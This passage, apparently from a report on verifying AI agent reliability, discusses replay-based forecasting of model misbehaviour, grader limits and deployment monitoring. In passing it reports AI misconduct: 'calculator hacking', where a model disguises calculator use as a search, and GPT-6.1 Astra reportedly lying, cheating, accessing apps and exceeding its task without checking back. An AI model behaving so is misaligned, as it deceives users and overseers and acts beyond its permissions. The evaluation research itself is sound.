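where t is the month, so a negative β means that the cars are improving per mile. Waymo's β was −0.021, an improvement of about 2% a month. With a standard error of 0.011, this looked like weak evidence of progress.

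That standard error assumes that monthly counts vary only as much as independent random events would, but the variance of Waymo's counts was 2.03 times as large. Correcting for this multiplies the standard error by √2.03, to 0.016, and the trend is no longer distinguishable from zero. Cruise and Pony AI still showed clear improvement after the same correction, at about 7% and 14% a month. Pan and colleagues conclude that, given Waymo's figures, it was right to keep monitoring and not to report progress.

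A refund desk could easily make the same mistake. If a faulty update causes ten wrong refunds in one afternoon, they are closer to one event than to ten. A chart that starts in a bad month will also make the agent seem to be improving. Disengagements are an imperfect measure too, because a car can behave dangerously without anyone taking over. Similarly, an agent's owner who counts only the cases where a clerk stepped in will miss the errors that no clerk caught.

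Agents lack most of what made these studies possible. California required companies to report their disengagements and mileage, but no such rule covers companies that use agents. Miles are also roughly comparable across companies, while an agent's "task" can be a single lookup or a week of programming. Human drivers' crash rates are public, but few companies know how often their clerks made mistakes with refunds. Agents' failures can also be harder to detect than a serious crash, since a customer's address can reach a stranger without anyone noticing. Pan and colleagues consider this lack of records the main obstacle for researchers. The statistical methods would work for agents too, but no public dataset records agents' failures together with their exposure, software versions, tools and permissions.

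Agents do have one advantage over cars, which is that a company can replay last month's requests with a new version.

### Replaying conversations to predict a new model's failures

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used such replays to forecast how often a new model would behave badly after release. They had access to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying information removed. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5 then checked the replies, using a separate prompt for each of the 20 kinds of bad behaviour, and the share it flagged was the forecast. After the release, they tested the forecast by having GPT-5 check real conversations with the new model in the same way.

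The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they looked at the results, although they had updated the forecasting software after the model came out. They made the forecasts for earlier models in hindsight. They compared the replays with two simpler methods: using difficult prompts that had caused bad behaviour before, and assuming nothing will change from the previous model.

| What the researchers compared | Replay | Simpler method |
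|---|---|---|
| Direction of change, for rates that changed by at least 1.5 times | right in 12 of 13 cases | difficult prompts: right in 7 of 13 |
| GPT-5.4's rates, 9 kinds of disallowed content | closer for 6 | difficult prompts: closer for 3 |
| GPT-5.4's rates, all 20 kinds | closer for 11 | previous model's rates: closer for 9 |
| GPT-5.4's rates, the 11 kinds that changed by at least 1.5 times | closer for 8 | previous model's rates: closer for 3 |

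The replays clearly beat difficult prompts at predicting whether a problem would get better or worse. However, the data did not support the preregistered hypothesis that replays would be more accurate than simply assuming no change from the previous model's rates (p = 0.66).

Replays predicted more accurately than a method that always predicts no change in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed a lot, and these cases matter most. But nobody knows before a release which rates will change, and selecting only the ones that did puts the no-change method at a disadvantage. A fairer reading is that replays can warn of large changes but also give some false warnings about rates that stay the same.

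OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 10 in 100,000 would typically mean a true rate of about 7 or 15. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the observed rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live product. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

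OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The refund agent's limit of 1 exposure in 10,000 requests is well within that range, if the company has enough old conversations. The owner would still need a wide margin. If the forecast could be off by a factor of 21, it would have to be below about 1 in 210,000 for the owner to safely assume that the agent meets the limit, and the method can't measure rates that low. If the forecast could be off by a factor of 2.5 at most, 1 in 25,000 would be low enough.

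The study's check on its forecasts also has a weakness, because the same graders produced both the forecast and the observed rate. If they miss half of all deceptive replies, both figures are half what they should be but still match. The study is therefore good evidence that replays predict what the graders will find after release. Whether replays also predict the true failure rate depends on how accurate the graders are. OpenAI had validated them beforehand, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they may be imperfect.

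Most of this evidence is about chat, where one reply follows one message. Agents are harder to replay because their tools depend on files and websites that have changed since, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers had another model imitate the tools for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. This model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of online services. A judge that had to pick the real session from a pair chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. When the imitating model didn't have those resources, the judge chose the imitation 11.6% of the time.

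When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions in this way, it behaved badly at roughly the same rates as in the originals. This shows the imitation is realistic, but replaying old sessions is a weaker test than predicting a new agent's failures, because the new agent may call tools in ways that don't appear in the old sessions.

Outsiders can't easily repeat any of this because, as OpenAI notes, real conversations are private. When the researchers tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the replays identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time. That is better than chance, but not accurate enough for an auditor who has to check a specific limit.

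### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release because of its test results, and confirmed the decision on 28 September. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), people had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its task without checking back.

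Giving up a planned release is expensive, so this is good evidence that the tests can change a decision. For GPT-6 Astra and similar models, OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff use it, and began monitoring everything the model does in internal use. Internal use is therefore a stage of the release, in which staff can report problems before customers have the model.

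The decision is weaker evidence that the tests can verify reliability. A model with high levels of deception fails often enough for tests of ordinary size to detect it, and one blocked model doesn't show how many unsuitable models would get through. Because customers never used GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody will find out how often it would have deceived them or whether the tests were too strict. Any study that compares predictions with results has this problem, since companies don't release the agents with the worst predicted results.

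### What a decisive study would look like

Companies already predict how their agents will perform and see the results, but they rarely write down the predictions in a form that the results could contradict. Doing so for many deployments would directly test existing evaluation methods. Before each release, the company would register the exact version of the agent and its harness, the requests it will handle, the definition of failure, and a predicted failure rate with an upper limit. It would also name the method behind the prediction, such as a benchmark, a test suite, human review or a replay. After the release, it would record every failure and the number of requests, and log each change to the agent.

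The people who count the failures shouldn't rely on the tools that made the prediction. If a model judge supplied the forecast, people should read a random sample of the live conversations, including ones the judge passed. The study would have to count the failures that guardrails stopped separately from those that took effect, because a low rate of failures taking effect might be due to either the agent or the guardrails. Each method would also have to predict failure rates more accurately than the assumption that the new version fails as often as the old one. That assumption requires no new testing, and OpenAI's replays weren't more accurate than it overall.

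The number of deployments matters as much as the number of requests. If a method's 95% limits are valid, the true failure rate should exceed its limit in about 1 deployment in 20. To show that this happens in fewer than 1 in 10, researchers could use 29 deployments if none exceeded the limit, but even with a valid method, that would happen only 23% of the time. For an 80% chance of success, they would need nearly 200 deployments. A company with a few agents can't run this study alone.

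Researchers could also use 200 deployments to test claims about rare failures, which hardly any owner can test alone. Suppose that the owners of 200 refund desks each claim at most 1 exposure in 10,000 requests, and each desk handles 10,000 requests in the following month. The expected total is then at most 200 exposures. An owner whose desk has two exposures can't tell whether the claim was wrong or the result was bad luck. But a total of 260 would be very unlikely if the claims were true and the exposures independent. The researchers would have to allow for clustered failures, as with Waymo's disengagements, because 200 desks that use the same model could all go wrong in the same week.

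The study could include shadow runs of agents that companies hold back. A rejected refund agent, for example, could receive copies of a month's requests with no ability to pay or send anything, and reviewers could count the mistakes it would have made. That would show whether the rejection was justified. Shadow runs would not be suitable for an agent that might break out of the test environment.

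A voluntary study would probably attract the companies with the best agents and the best records, and their results would be too favourable to apply to the rest. California avoided this by making reports a condition of testing cars on its roads. Utah's agreement with Doctronic already requires monthly counts of requests, reviews and agreement. To begin such a study with its pilots, the state would mainly have to require each company to also report, before the first patient signs up, the failure rate it expects.
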